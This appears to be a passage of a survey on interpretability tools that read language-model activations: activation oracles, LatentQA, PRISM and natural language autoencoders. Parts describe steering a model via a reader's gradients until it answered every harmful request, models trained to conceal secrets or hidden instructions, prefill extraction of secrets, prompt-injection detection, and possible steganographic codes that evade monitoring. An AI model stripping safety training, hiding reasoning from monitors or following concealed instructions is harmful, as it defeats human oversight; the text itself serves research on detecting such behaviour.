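Most language-model readers start as copies of their targets, which makes injection easy. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* tested whether a copy also gives better explanations than other models. The researchers trained several readers on one target, Llama-3.1-8B. Each reader received at its embedding layer the direction of a sparse autoencoder feature, and learned to write the feature's label. Readers whose vectors differed in length from the target's also needed a projection, a matrix that converts the target's vectors to the reader's format.

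The table gives two of the results. The middle column shows how well the readers' labels for new features matched reference labels, as judged by a language model. The right-hand column scores the readers' descriptions of full activations, which the readers were not trained on. Another model used each description to predict where in other texts the target's activations would point in the same direction. The score is the correlation between prediction and measurement, multiplied by 100.

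| Reader | Agreement on features | Score on full activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (copy of the target) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B (earlier version) | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (chat version) | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B (different family) | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, projection starting from random values | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, projection trained beforehand | 74.1 | 33.8 |
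| Untrained copy, best of five scales | 40.1 | 43.3 |

The copy and closely related models did best, and a much larger model from the same family did worse. On full activations, the 70-billion-parameter reader scored below an untrained copy, although the untrained copy was given five attempts. The trained copy also needed less data. With 0.8% of the training features, it reached 89% of its final score on full activations, while Qwen3-8B reached 46% of its own final score, which was lower.

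The same pattern appeared when the researchers asked readers to predict the effects of interventions on a different target, Qwen3-8B. In one task, the readers predicted how replacing some of the target's activations would change its output. A trained copy of Qwen3-8B was exactly right 64% of the time, and a trained Llama-3.1-8B was exactly right 54% of the time. In another task, they predicted how removing a hint from the prompt would change the target's answer to a multiple-choice question. The copy scored 83% and Llama scored 58%. The researchers conclude that models have "privileged access" to their own computations, meaning they can learn to explain themselves better than other models can.

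Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept the pattern but explain it more modestly. A model necessarily works in its own representation space, whereas a different model first has to learn how the target's vectors correspond to its own. On this account, the copy's advantage comes from the architecture and is not evidence of a special ability to inspect itself.

The results with features and full activations fit this explanation well. Llama-3-8B did as well as the copy, although it is not the target. The 70-billion-parameter reader improved greatly when the researchers first trained its projection to map the target's activations onto the reader's own activations for the same text. Its poor score with a random starting projection is also partly due to the method, since training could make only restricted changes to the projection matrix.

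The hint task needs a further explanation because it involves no injection, and so no foreign vector to translate. A copy can still have an advantage there because it can process the question much as the target would and report the result. Singh and colleagues describe this kind of self-simulation when discussing an earlier study in which models predicted their own behaviour. Self-simulation gives the copy access to information that another model lacks, but it does not require the copy to represent its own states as its own.

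Both explanations support building a reader from the target model or a close relative. The reader does not have to match the target exactly. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on the original models and then used them on fine-tuned versions without further training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also report good transfer between versions of a model, though they did not study it carefully.

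By contrast, Caciularu and Ghandeharioun found that inserting activations from Vicuna 7B into the larger Vicuna 13B almost always produced better descriptions of named entities than inserting them back into Vicuna 7B. They scored the descriptions by how much their wording overlapped with Wikipedia's. A larger model probably knows more about the entities and writes better descriptions, so it could score higher without extracting any more information from the activations.

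### Training the target to report its own states

A reader copied from the target is still a separate model that receives a saved activation. Some researchers instead want the target to report on itself while it runs. In 2025 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added vectors for particular concepts to Claude models' activations and found that the models could sometimes tell that someone had injected a "thought". Singh and colleagues repeated the test on open models and added a condition in which they left the activations unaltered but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often classified this as an injection too. When the researchers offered prompt manipulation as a third possible answer, neither model could reliably distinguish it from injection. The models may have detected only that something was unusual.

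Training could produce more specific reports. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (October 2026), Tang, Kim and colleagues trained small models to report quantities that researchers can measure exactly. These included a single neuron's activation, how strongly an attention step links two tokens, and whether a sparse autoencoder feature is active.

After ordinary fine-tuning, the reports closely matched the true values on new text. Tang and colleagues then overwrote the value inside the model and checked whether the report changed with it. The reports did change for some early-layer neurons, with correlations as high as 0.86. For late-layer signals, the reports tracked the new values no better than chance, except at the last token. The models had learned to infer the usual value from other information in the text, which Tang and colleagues call causal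 bypass.

Their remedy was to overwrite values during training as well:

loss = w · (error on natural values) + (1 − w) · (error on overwritten values) + β · (change from the original model's predictions)

The weight w balances the two kinds of error, and β limits how far the model drifts from its original behaviour. Reports of overwritten values improved greatly, mostly in the middle layers, while reports of natural values stayed the same or improved slightly. The skill carried over to new token positions but not to neurons or layers absent from training, so such a model cannot yet help with signals that its developers did not think to include in training.

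In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, also published in October, Geiping (2026) trained mixture-of-experts models to answer questions about their internal processing in ordinary conversation. In these models, a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. One question was which expert the router ranked highest for the word "cat" at layer 17. In one of the models, a random guess would be right one time in 256. Because some words usually go to the same expert, Geiping gave less weight in training to questions that a simple lookup table could answer. The models learned to report the chosen expert, the uncertainty of their next-word prediction and logit-lens readings, with little loss of general ability. They did not learn to report the top expert's share of the routing weight.

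Geiping also found a natural test for bypass. Small rounding differences between two ways of running the same model can change which expert wins a near-tie, even when the text is identical. The trained model usually named one of the two tied experts, but it identified the winner no better than chance. Its report therefore reflects roughly what the router computes, and may not depend on the router's actual choice. When Geiping forced the router to choose differently, however, the reports' accuracy stayed well above chance in most conditions, which suggests that they depend at least partly on the actual choice.

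Training a model to report on itself changes the model that people wanted to read, a problem that a separate reader avoids. When Tang and colleagues switched off the trained adapter while the model processed the text and switched it on only for the report, the reports still matched natural values but fell to chance accuracy on overwritten ones. The model therefore had to process the text differently to report overwritten values accurately. Geiping likewise found that internal quantities such as the chosen expert shifted during training, so he had to remeasure the correct answers at each step.

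### Weaker readers for stronger targets

The results so far favour a reader that closely resembles its target. The main argument for a weaker, less similar reader is trust. If the target tends to deceive people, a reader that starts with the same weights may do so too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conjecture that training a reader to describe activations completely may make it report honestly even when the target would not. A weaker model whose behaviour people have already studied would not inherit a tendency to deceive from the target.

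A weaker reader might also add fewer conclusions of its own. Anthropic's summary of the activation oracle work gives the example of a target that has represented several facts about a user without inferring that the user is Irish. A capable reader could make that inference itself and present it as the target's belief. A weaker one would be less able to do so and would cost less to run.

A weak reader may fail to express a concept that only the stronger model has. If its vectors have fewer dimensions than the target's, a linear projection must discard part of each activation, which could include what people were looking for. The main experiments in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* used readers of about the target's size or larger, and the Vicuna comparison used a larger reader, so neither measures this loss. The closest evidence is the phi-2 reader in *Meta-Models*,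 which had some success at detecting lies in a model about three times its size. This shows that a smaller model can extract a simple yes-or-no property, but describing the plans of a far more capable model is much harder.

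## Training a reader on questions with known answers

A language model becomes a more reliable reader if it trains on activations paired with questions and correct answers. People cannot read these answers off the activations, so researchers need another way to get them. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2026; first released in December 2024) gives the target model an instruction and then asks the reader about activations that the target computes afterwards.

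### A hidden instruction supplies the answer

In the prompt "Imagine you are a pirate. What color is the sky?", the first sentence is the control and the second is the stimulus. The target's attention steps carry information from the control to the stimulus tokens, so the activations for the question about the sky should contain some trace of the pirate instruction. The reader receives those activations and a question about how the assistant will speak, and learns to answer "Like a pirate".

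In early experiments, readers trained this way often failed on new examples. A reader that receives activations for the control can take a shortcut and recover the words of the instruction directly from them, so Pan and colleagues withheld those activations in part of the data. They also found that the target did not always follow the instruction, which would make the supposedly correct answer wrong, so they had a stronger model, OpenAI's o1-preview, write replies that did follow it. The same model wrote the questions and answers.

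In one example from the dataset, the control is "In your next reply, please try to evoke a brief sense of triumphant hubris." The stimulus is a message from a user who is thinking about setting ambitious goals but feels hesitant. The reply urges the user to aim high and boasts that the assistant easily beat its own last goal. Three training items come from this conversation:

| Activations the reader receives | Question | Answer (shortened) |
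|---|---|---|
| Control | In what way does the assistant craft its responses to the user? | With a brief show of confident victory |
| Stimulus only | How will the model express itself when asked about past difficulties? | With an air of superiority, as if they had been easy to overcome |
| Stimulus and reply | If the conversation is about realistic expectations, how should the model contribute? | By suggesting that others may need them, but that it normally gets extraordinary results |

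The last two questions describe situations that never arise in the conversation, so the reader has to work out what the instruction implies. The control sets a goal in 4,670 of the full dataset's 16,732 examples, sets a persona in 3,359, and supplies information for the target to use in 8,703.

The reader starts as a copy of the target, Llama-3-8B-Instruct in the main experiments, and training adjusts only a small adapter. It receives activations from layer 15, near the middle of the target. If the correct answer consists of tokens a₁, a₂ and so on, training minimises

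loss = − sum over t of log p(aₜ | activations, question, earlier answer tokens)

Training uses the usual language-model loss, except that the reader's input includes activations. If the reader assigns a probability of 0.9 to the correct token, that token adds about 0.11 to the loss. If it assigns 0.5, the token adds about 0.69.

Pan and colleagues tested the reader on dialogues in which a hidden system prompt told the target to pretend to be a particular person. The reader received activations from the user's messages only, and GPT-4o used its answers to pick a name from a list of 25. None of these people had appeared in the reader's training. When all 25 were scientists, this method identified the right one 19 percentage points more often than GPT-4 did from the text of the dialogue, including the replies. Accuracy on the scientists rose with model size, from 12% when target and reader had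 1 billion parameters to 88% at 3 billion and 92% at 8 billion. The activations clearly contained information from the system prompt that was missing from the dialogue, and GPT-4 did not receive that prompt.

In another test, the reader received activations for a phrase such as "LeBron James" and answered a factual question, such as which sport he plays. It averaged 70% accuracy across six kinds of fact, compared with 38% for linear probes trained on each task and 32% for Patchscopes. The reader has an advantage over the probes because it is a language model. For example, it can recognise a country from the activations and recall the currency from its own weights.

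### Changing the target through the reader

A trained reader can also be used to change the target. Software can calculate how a small change to each number in the reader's input would affect its loss. Pan and colleagues give the reader activations from an ordinary prompt, together with a question and the answer they would like to be true, such as "How will the model speak?" and "Like a pirate". They then compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation h:

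g = ∂ loss / ∂h

A small step from h to h − η · g, where η sets the step size, makes the reader slightly more likely to give the desired answer. Many such steps would produce an activation that the reader describes as belonging to a pirate. In practice, the researchers backpropagate the gradient into the target's layers and use it to update an adapter there. The target then produces such activations without the reader running alongside it.

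This method reduced the target's bias modestly. The target rated the stereotyped version as more likely in 60.9% of sentence pairs that differed only in a stereotype, down from 64.3%. A standard method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected texts reduced this to 61.7%. Steering the target towards being a rogue biologist, hacker or chemist had a much larger effect. The target gave no harmful answers to 30 harmful requests without steering, but with it the target answered all of them harmfully and also included unrequested harmful content in its responses to 87% of 30 harmless requests.

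Like the swaps of J-lens concepts, these experiments give some evidence that the reader detects information that the target uses rather than merely encodes. They also show that a reader can help someone with access to the target's weights remove its safety training.

### More data and more kinds of question

Karvonen and colleagues wanted a reader that could answer almost any question, including questions unlike those in its training. They trained their activation oracles on about a million examples of three kinds:

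| Task | Examples | What the oracle does | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| System-prompt questions | 64,000 | Describes how an assistant with a hidden instruction behaves | The LatentQA data |
| Classification | 336,000 | Answers yes or no, for example on whether "The city of Paris is in Italy" is true | Labels from seven existing datasets |
| Context prediction | 600,000 | Writes the text just before or just after the activations | The text itself |

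Context prediction needs no labelling, so the number of examples is limited only by the amount of text available. Half of the text came from web pages and half from chat logs. For classification, the oracle usually received a single activation from near the end of the text, to make text inversion harder. Training took little compute, about 10 GPU-hours for Qwen3-8B and 90 for Llama-3.3-70B.

Karvonen and colleagues trained three oracles on Qwen3-8B to separate the effect of the training data's variety from that of its quantity. The first had 400,000 examples of system-prompt questions and classification. The second had the same number of examples, but 60% of them were context prediction. It did better than the first on most tests despite having seen far fewer labelled answers. The third, trained on all million examples, did best overall. Across 12 combinations of model and test, the full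 mixture gave the best score in ten and was within the margin of error of the best in the other two. The researchers also tried training on explanations of about 45,000 sparse autoencoder features, but the results were mixed and they left this task out.

### Tests on models that keep secrets

The main tests used target models that researchers had fine-tuned to hold a secret. The oracles had been trained only on activations from the models as they were before this fine-tuning. Three kinds of target came from *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025).

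In the Taboo test, each of 20 models gives hints about its own secret word without ever saying it. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) describes training such a model on short conversations, written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, in which the assistant gives hints and the user either guesses wrongly or asks for another hint. The word never appears in the training data, so the model has to infer it from the hints. Testers then ask for the word directly, with prompts such as "Just spell the secret word for me, letter by letter." The model refuses, and the oracle reads the activations for that prompt and answers "What is the secret word in this text?"

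For one of the other two kinds of secret, some models learned to give answers suited to a user of one gender while denying that they knew the user's gender. For the other, the side-constraint test gives Llama-3.3-70B an extra instruction in Base64, an encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits. The model follows the instruction but does not reveal it.

With activations for the whole prompt, the oracle found the Taboo word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. It identified the user's gender 97% of the time. On the side constraint, it scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best such method. A method that needs no access to the internals scored higher than both by starting the user's next message with words such as "The secret is" and letting the model finish the sentence.

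These scores depend partly on choices that would be hard for a real auditor, who could not compare the options by accuracy without already knowing the secret. Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions for each test and kept the one that did better on separate validation prompts. The choice of tokens also mattered on Taboo, where an oracle trained only on the LatentQA data scored 4.4% when given activations for the whole prompt and 21.6% when given only the activation at the marker that opens the assistant's turn.

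In another test, Karvonen and colleagues asked the oracle a more open question, "Can you describe what is happening in this text?" They first fine-tuned six models to give bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports, mixing in ordinary chat data. They then ran each model and its original version on the same harmless prompt, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and gave the oracle the differences. An agent based on GPT-5 used ten of the oracle's descriptions to guess what the fine-tuning had been about.

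The agent averaged about 2 out of 5, meaning it identified the subject, such as finance, but not that the advice was bad. An earlier method that had to be tuned for the task scored about the same. Higher scores may not have been possible, because only one of the six models showed significant bad behavior outside its subject.

The oracles did less well at extracting ordinary facts. In PersonaQA, the targets had learned the nationalities and tastes of 100 invented people, and the prompt contained only a person's name. Oracles for the three open models gave the correct fact about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for untrained copies, while the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The open targets output more than 80% of the facts correctly when asked directly, but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions of the same questions. Their activations may therefore not have encoded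 the facts very robustly.

### Questions about the target's own reasoning

Bauer and colleagues examined the LatentQA data in June 2026 and concluded that it probably encourages vague answers and guessing. Its questions are often about a detail of a complicated prompt, and the activations may not encode that detail in a form the oracle can recover. When they don't, the oracle can still reduce its loss by guessing. The questions are also about the prompt rather than the model's own reasoning, and o1, which wrote them, is now outdated.

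Their replacement uses the target's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads a complete chain of thought, splits it into a prefix and a suffix, and writes a question about the suffix. The oracle has to answer from the prefix's activations. For example, if the target is about to abandon an approach, Sonnet might ask what the target will try next, which the suffix shows. Sonnet has to choose questions that are hard to answer from the prefix's text but plausibly answerable from its activations. Sonnet does not receive the activations, so it can only estimate which questions are answerable from them.

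To measure the effect, Bauer and colleagues built AObench, a set of 11 tests on which guessing scores zero. Besides Taboo, the tests include predicting whether the target is about to revise its reasoning, and which option it would choose if interrupted partway through a multiple-choice question. An oracle for Qwen3-8B trained with the original method scored 0.244. Replacing only the LatentQA data raised this to 0.310, the largest single step. Three more changes raised the score to 0.435: activations from five neighbouring layers, context prediction on the target's own reasoning instead of web pages, and a stronger injection. On its own, the change to context prediction raised the original score from 0.244 to 0.274.

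Bauer and colleagues consider this gain marginal and put more weight on how much easier the oracle is to use. It followed instructions better and gave more specific answers, and its specificity score rose from 0.076 to 0.205. The researchers also warn that language models are noisy judges of open-ended answers.

The same researchers trained oracles on narrow tasks, each with a fixed question. The oracles consistently matched linear probes but never significantly beat them. This is another reason to use a probe, which needs far less compute, wherever labelled examples exist.

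### Recovering a list of instructions

Bauer and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in which a language model judged the oracle's answers and training favoured the ones it rated highly. Some test scores rose and others fell, mainly because the judge could not reliably tell good answers from bad ones. Judging is easier when the judge can compare an answer with a known list. In *PRISM*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) used this approach to train a reader that recovers all the instructions in a prompt.

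The reader receives activations from layer 16 of Qwen3.5-9B for the last 128 tokens of a reply, but no activations for the prompt's tokens and no question. It outputs a bulleted list of the instructions, prohibitions and goals in the prompt. Gressel and colleagues created the labels by having Qwen3.5-9B extract such a list from the text of each of about 280,000 prompts. People checked a sample of 180 items and found 176 correct.

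Training begins with the same kind of loss as LatentQA. That loss penalises a correct instruction if the wording differs, and it does not single out the errors that matter most, which are missing and invented instructions. In the next stage, the reader writes several lists for the same activations, a judge compares each with the correct list, and training makes the better ones more likely. The reward is

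reward = coverage − 0.4 × unsupported share − length penalty

Coverage is the share of the prompt's instructions that the list includes, and the unsupported share is the share of listed items that have no basis. If a prompt has six instructions and the reader lists four of them plus one invented item, coverage is 4/6 and the unsupported share is 1/5. The reward is 0.67 − 0.08 = 0.59, with no length penalty because the list is neither very short nor very long. The reward penalizes missing instructions more than invented ones because a person reading the list can notice an invented item but not a missing one.

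The test set had 1,000 prompts. A quarter were ordinary requests, and another quarter set constraints such as a role or a format. The rest contained either a covert objective or an injected instruction. The training data included neither kind, and the researchers kept only cases in which the target obeyed.

| System | Coverage of all instructions | Unsupported share | Coverage of covert and injected instructions |
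|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 76.7% | 2.0% | 76.0% |
| PRISM without reinforcement learning | 69.1% | 3.7% | 67.2% |
| Activation oracle for the same target | 53.6% | 0.6% | 44.8% |
| LatentQA reader for the same target | 44.2% | 2.1% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.5, given only the text of the reply | 59.0% | 0.0% | 54.6% |

The oracle and the LatentQA reader tended to summarise the prompt in one sentence. GPT-5.5, which was given no activations, found more instructions than either of them. PRISM did better than GPT-5.5, but it had been trained on this exact task. On 24,953 examples from three public collections of prompt injections, PRISM's coverage was 77.2%.

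Some of what PRISM recovers comes from the reply itself. Gressel and colleagues kept each reply fixed but stopped its tokens from attending to the prompt while they recorded the activations. Coverage fell from 76.7% to 53.8% overall, and from 64.6% to 32.8% on prompts with covert objectives. The remaining coverage must come from the reply's wording. The researchers treat the drop as only a rough measure of what the prompt contributes, because the reader had never trained on activations recorded this way.

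PRISM's labels record what the prompt told the target to do, whether or not the target did it. On one collection of 1,500 harmful requests, the target never complied, yet PRISM still recovered 61.5% of the harmful instructions. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever PRISM recovered a harmful instruction would therefore also flag attacks that the target had resisted. Gressel and colleagues propose labels that mark whether the target followed, refused or ignored each instruction.

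### Where known answers run out

All of these training signals take their answers from a text, and researchers assume that the activation encodes those answers too. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that they have no ground truth for activations and that their reader may therefore give made-up answers. Training rewards the reader for giving the labeled answer even if the target model did not encode it.

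People can train a reader only on cases where they know the answer, as with the reporter in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. Nobody has labelled examples of a model concealing an undiscovered plan, so researchers have to hope that what the reader learns from known cases carries over. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists this kind of generalisation among the technical challenges for LatentQA.

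The secret-keeping tests are encouraging, but researchers had planted the secrets, and the question "What is the secret word in this text?" presupposed that there was one. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, oracles will not answer questions that people do not know to ask.

Bauer and colleagues expect natural language autoencoders to be a better starting point, because their training signal comes from the activation itself. They suggest using one to generate many descriptions of the same activation and writing training questions about the topics the descriptions agree on.

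## Training a reader by rebuilding the activation from its description

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) can learn from activations without anyone knowing what they encode. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, explains that nobody can check directly whether a description of an activation is accurate, so Anthropic trains a second model to rebuild the activation from the description alone. A description counts as good if the rebuilt activation is close to the original. Any text can supply training examples, because the only target needed is the original activation.

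Where a sparse autoencoder compresses an activation into a list of feature strengths, an NLA compresses it into a few short paragraphs of English.

### The verbalizer, the reconstructor and the score

The verbalizer is a full copy of the target model that receives the activation in place of a placeholder's embedding and writes a description. The reconstructor is a copy of the target that keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from, and it reads the description inside a fixed prompt. A learned matrix with an added constant then maps the reconstructor's activation at the prompt's last token to the rebuilt activation. Šekrst and Geld (2026) explain in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the design needs this mapping because the reconstructor's activation comes from reading a description, while the target's comes from the original text, and the two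 kinds of vector lie in different regions of the same space.

If h is the original activation, z the description and R(z) the rebuilt activation, training minimises

loss = average of |h − R(z)|²

over many activations and over the descriptions that the verbalizer might write for each. Researchers first scale both vectors to length 1, so only their directions matter. The error then depends on the angle between them, in a form that Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, write out:

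|h − R(z)|² = 2 · (1 − cosine of the angle between h and R(z))

The error is 0 if the two vectors point in the same direction, 2 if they are at right angles and 4 if they point in opposite directions.

An error is hard to interpret by itself, because a model's activations may all be fairly similar, and then even a fixed guess would come close. The fraction of variance explained, or FVE, therefore compares the loss with the error from always guessing the mean activation:

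FVE = 1 − loss / (average of |h − mean activation|²)

Suppose every rebuilt vector has a cosine of 0.88 with its original. The loss is 2 × (1 − 0.88) = 0.24. If always guessing the mean gives a loss of 0.80, the FVE is 1 − 0.24/0.80 = 0.70.

### One training step

Each training step begins with a batch of activations from a large collection of text. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and the reconstructor rebuilds an activation from every description. For Qwen3-8B, Bazzani and Mossing used 256 activations per step and eight descriptions of each. The reward for a description is its negative reconstruction error, so a smaller error means a higher reward.

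The table shows how this might go for the activation at the end of the spider sentence, with four invented descriptions and invented scores.

| Description | Cosine | Error | Compared with the group's average error of 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recipe listing its ingredients | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.30 worse |
| A fact about an animal | 0.75 | 0.50 | The same |
| A fact about an insect's body | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.10 better |
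| A fact about a spider's body, with a number of legs expected next | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.20 better |

The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning. For their open models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use GRPO, which compares the rewards within each group. The update makes the spider and insect descriptions more likely and the recipe less likely. Ordinary gradient training would not work here, because the verbalizer's output is a series of separate word choices. Software can change how probable each word is, but it cannot shift "insect" slightly towards "spider" and measure the effect on the error.

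The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to predict the original activations from the same descriptions. It takes one gradient step in parallel with the verbalizer's update. Within a step, the reconstructor is a fixed scorer for the verbalizer's reward, but over thousands of steps each model adapts to the other.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also changed the verbalizer's reward by adding a penalty for drifting from how it wrote at the start of reinforcement learning, and by taking a logarithm of the error. They took the logarithm to limit the influence of a few unusually long activations in Gemma-3-27B, but this was no longer necessary once they scaled every activation to the same length. In informal trials without the logarithm, training was slower, but the descriptions were considerably better written at the same FVE.

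### Why training starts from written summaries

The loss rewards any description that helps the reconstructor, even an unreadable one. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started from plain copies of the target model, training was unstable. The verbalizer had never received a mid-layer activation as a token embedding, and it wrote nonsense. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the FVE rose.

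They therefore begin with a warm start, a round of supervised training on written summaries. They cut text snippets off at random points and save the target's activation at the last token. Claude Opus 4.5 then reads each snippet and lists the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict what comes next. One snippet, about Korean history, stops partway through the title "Annals of the Joseon Dynasty". In its summary, Claude notes that the rest of the title has to come next, and mentions the formal style and the cabinet meeting the text is about to describe. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to do the reverse. The warm start typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

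The warm start brings back some of the problem that NLAs were meant to avoid. Claude sees the text but not the activation, so its summary is a guess about what the target computed, much like the answers in the LatentQA data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. They tried to limit these by using mostly web-style text instead of chats, because a model predicting ordinary text has no assistant character whose thoughts Claude might imagine. They did not study this carefully. At least the style of Claude's summaries carries over to the finished NLAs, which still write in short paragraphs with bold topic headings.

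Reinforcement learning then raised the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8 for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, it rose from 0.38 to 0.71. According to its model card, Hugging Face's *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*, the released pair for Qwen2.5-7B reaches 0.752 on data like its training data, which was half chats and half web pages. Each doubling of the number of training steps raises the FVE by about the same amount.

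The descriptions also became more informative. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the three Claude NLAs on five tests where they could anticipate what an activation should encode, and scores rose during training on all five. Some gains were small, such as the Opus 4.6 NLA's improvement from 83% to 86% on a classification test. A language model that could read the full text would probably do well on all five, so the tests are useful for comparing NLAs with each other but do not show that an NLA is the best tool for the task.

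FVE is a poor guide for comparing NLAs of different models. The Opus 4.6 NLA had a lower FVE than the two Haiku NLAs throughout training, yet it did best on four of the five tests. The reason is unclear because the target models and training budgets differed. FVE also compares only vectors, so it doesn't measure whether the sentences in a description are true.

Chalnev independently developed a very similar method at about the same time, called *cycle-consistent activation oracles*. The name refers to the idea that a text translated into another language and back should end up close to the original. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe Chalnev's version as a verbalizer and reconstructor with a supervised warm start, trained by reinforcement learning to rebuild activations, with a penalty for drift. Their own work differs in several implementation details, applies the method to much larger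 models, and tests it as an auditing tool.

### Vectors that the verbalizer never trained on

An NLA trains on one activation at a time, from one layer of one model. Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested what the four released open NLAs do with other vectors. For word analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen", they added the activations for "king" and "woman", subtracted the one for "man", and gave the result to the verbalizer. With activations taken at the words themselves, 80% to 87% of the descriptions named the fourth word, "queen" in this example. The descriptions almost never named the subtracted word.

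To check whether the verbalizer was simply describing "woman" and drifting to a related word, Blasi Núñez and colleagues looked only at analogies where the third word's activation alone never led the verbalizer to mention the fourth. The fourth word still appeared in 77% to 82% of descriptions of the combined vector. This suggests that the verbalizer responds fairly systematically to the direction of the whole vector. Results were weaker at later token positions, except for Llama-3.3-70B.

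The same researchers tested the NLAs on activations from fine-tuned versions of their target models. For lightly fine-tuned models, the FVE fell noticeably only with the largest target, Llama-3.3-70B. An auditor may therefore be able to reuse an NLA on a new version of a model without training another.

NLAs have more trouble with directions that do not come from a running model. Johnny Lin and David Chanin (2026) tested such directions in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, written for Neuronpedia, a website that hosts a public demonstration of two of the open NLAs. They gave a verbalizer the directions of sparse autoencoder features and sometimes got reasonable labels. When they gave the reconstructor a feature's existing label, its output was almost always a very bad match for the feature. They call these trials unscientific and do not know why the verbalizer sometimes succeeds.

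### Tests for hidden codes

The two halves of an NLA train together for a long time, so they could develop a code that people cannot read, which researchers call steganography. The verbalizer might, for example, use a particular word order to pass the reconstructor information that is not in the meaning of the sentences. The warm start makes this less likely at first, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think enough further training would probably lead to it.

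Rewriting a description before the reconstructor receives it tests whether the description carries information in a code. If the information is in the ordinary meaning of the text, a rewrite that keeps the meaning should do little harm. Paraphrasing a description, shuffling its bullet points and translating it into French all lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Removing contradictory statements and shortening the description to two or three sentences each lowered the FVE substantially, but these rewrites also remove information, so the larger drops are not clear evidence of a code.

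Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran a separate test on a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, expecting to find a private code. Another model reworded 60 descriptions without changing their meaning. The median rewording moved the reconstructor's output only 2.1% as far as substituting a description of a different activation would. Shuffling the words moved it 15.2% as far.

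Denamganaï concludes that any private convention in this NLA lies in word order rather than word choice. But shuffling also destroys much of the ordinary meaning of English, so its larger effect need not involve a private convention. Less reassuringly, about 5% of the rewordings moved the output by more than 25%, even though a language model judged their meaning unchanged, and a person reading them could not tell which ones they were. The rewording model also came from the same family as the target, so it may share tendencies with the NLA.

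A verbalizer could also score well by copying the text that produced the activation. It cannot copy many of the training texts in full because they are longer than the descriptions, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some sentences quoted word for word. Bazzani and Mossing found much more quoting when they gave a verbalizer the activations of 12 consecutive tokens. On average, its descriptions repeated 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 for a standard NLA.

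They then trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of the text and got an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the NLA with 12 activations. Recent words that anyone could read in the transcript were therefore enough to get most of the NLA's score, so a good FVE does not by itself show that a description contains anything about the target's unspoken reasoning. Bazzani and Mossing do not think the quoting is a major problem at present, because this NLA did about as well as the standard one on most of their other tests.

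### Changing a rhyme by editing a description

Another way to test a description is to change it and see whether the target's behaviour changes too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude Opus 4.6 normally finishes it with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before the model began the second line, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit several times. If the model had planned the rhyme by then, changing the plan should change the ending.

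The researchers edited the description, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other:

Δ = R(edited description) − R(original description)

Subtracting removes most of what the two versions have in common and leaves a direction for the edit. They added this direction to the target's activation at the line break only:

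h′ = h + α · |h| · Δ / |Δ|

The factor α sets the strength relative to the length of the original activation. At α = 0.5 and above, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house", each about equally often. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report a success rate of roughly 50%. Some failures were incoherent, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

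Replacing the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently on Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA at the layer where earlier research had located the planning. It may have failed on Opus because the NLA was at the wrong layer, the plan was spread over several tokens, or the rebuilt activation was too inaccurate.

The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the added direction might have made the model more likely to say "mouse" whether or not it had a plan. To avoid this problem, a second experiment used an edit that did not name the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while its system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's descriptions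 and added the resulting direction at one token of the system prompt. The model gave odd numbers more often, and the effect was larger than with a random direction. Because the edit did not mention odd numbers, this result suggests it changed something the model used to choose a number.

They interpret this as evidence that the descriptions capture what the model believes about the reward. Šekrst and Geld argue for a weaker reading, in which adding the direction works like telling the model in a prompt that even numbers are penalised. The direction would affect a representation of the instructions, or a tendency towards one kind of answer, in the same way as a belief. The behaviour also changes with small details of the prompt, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

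### Longer training can make useful readings worse

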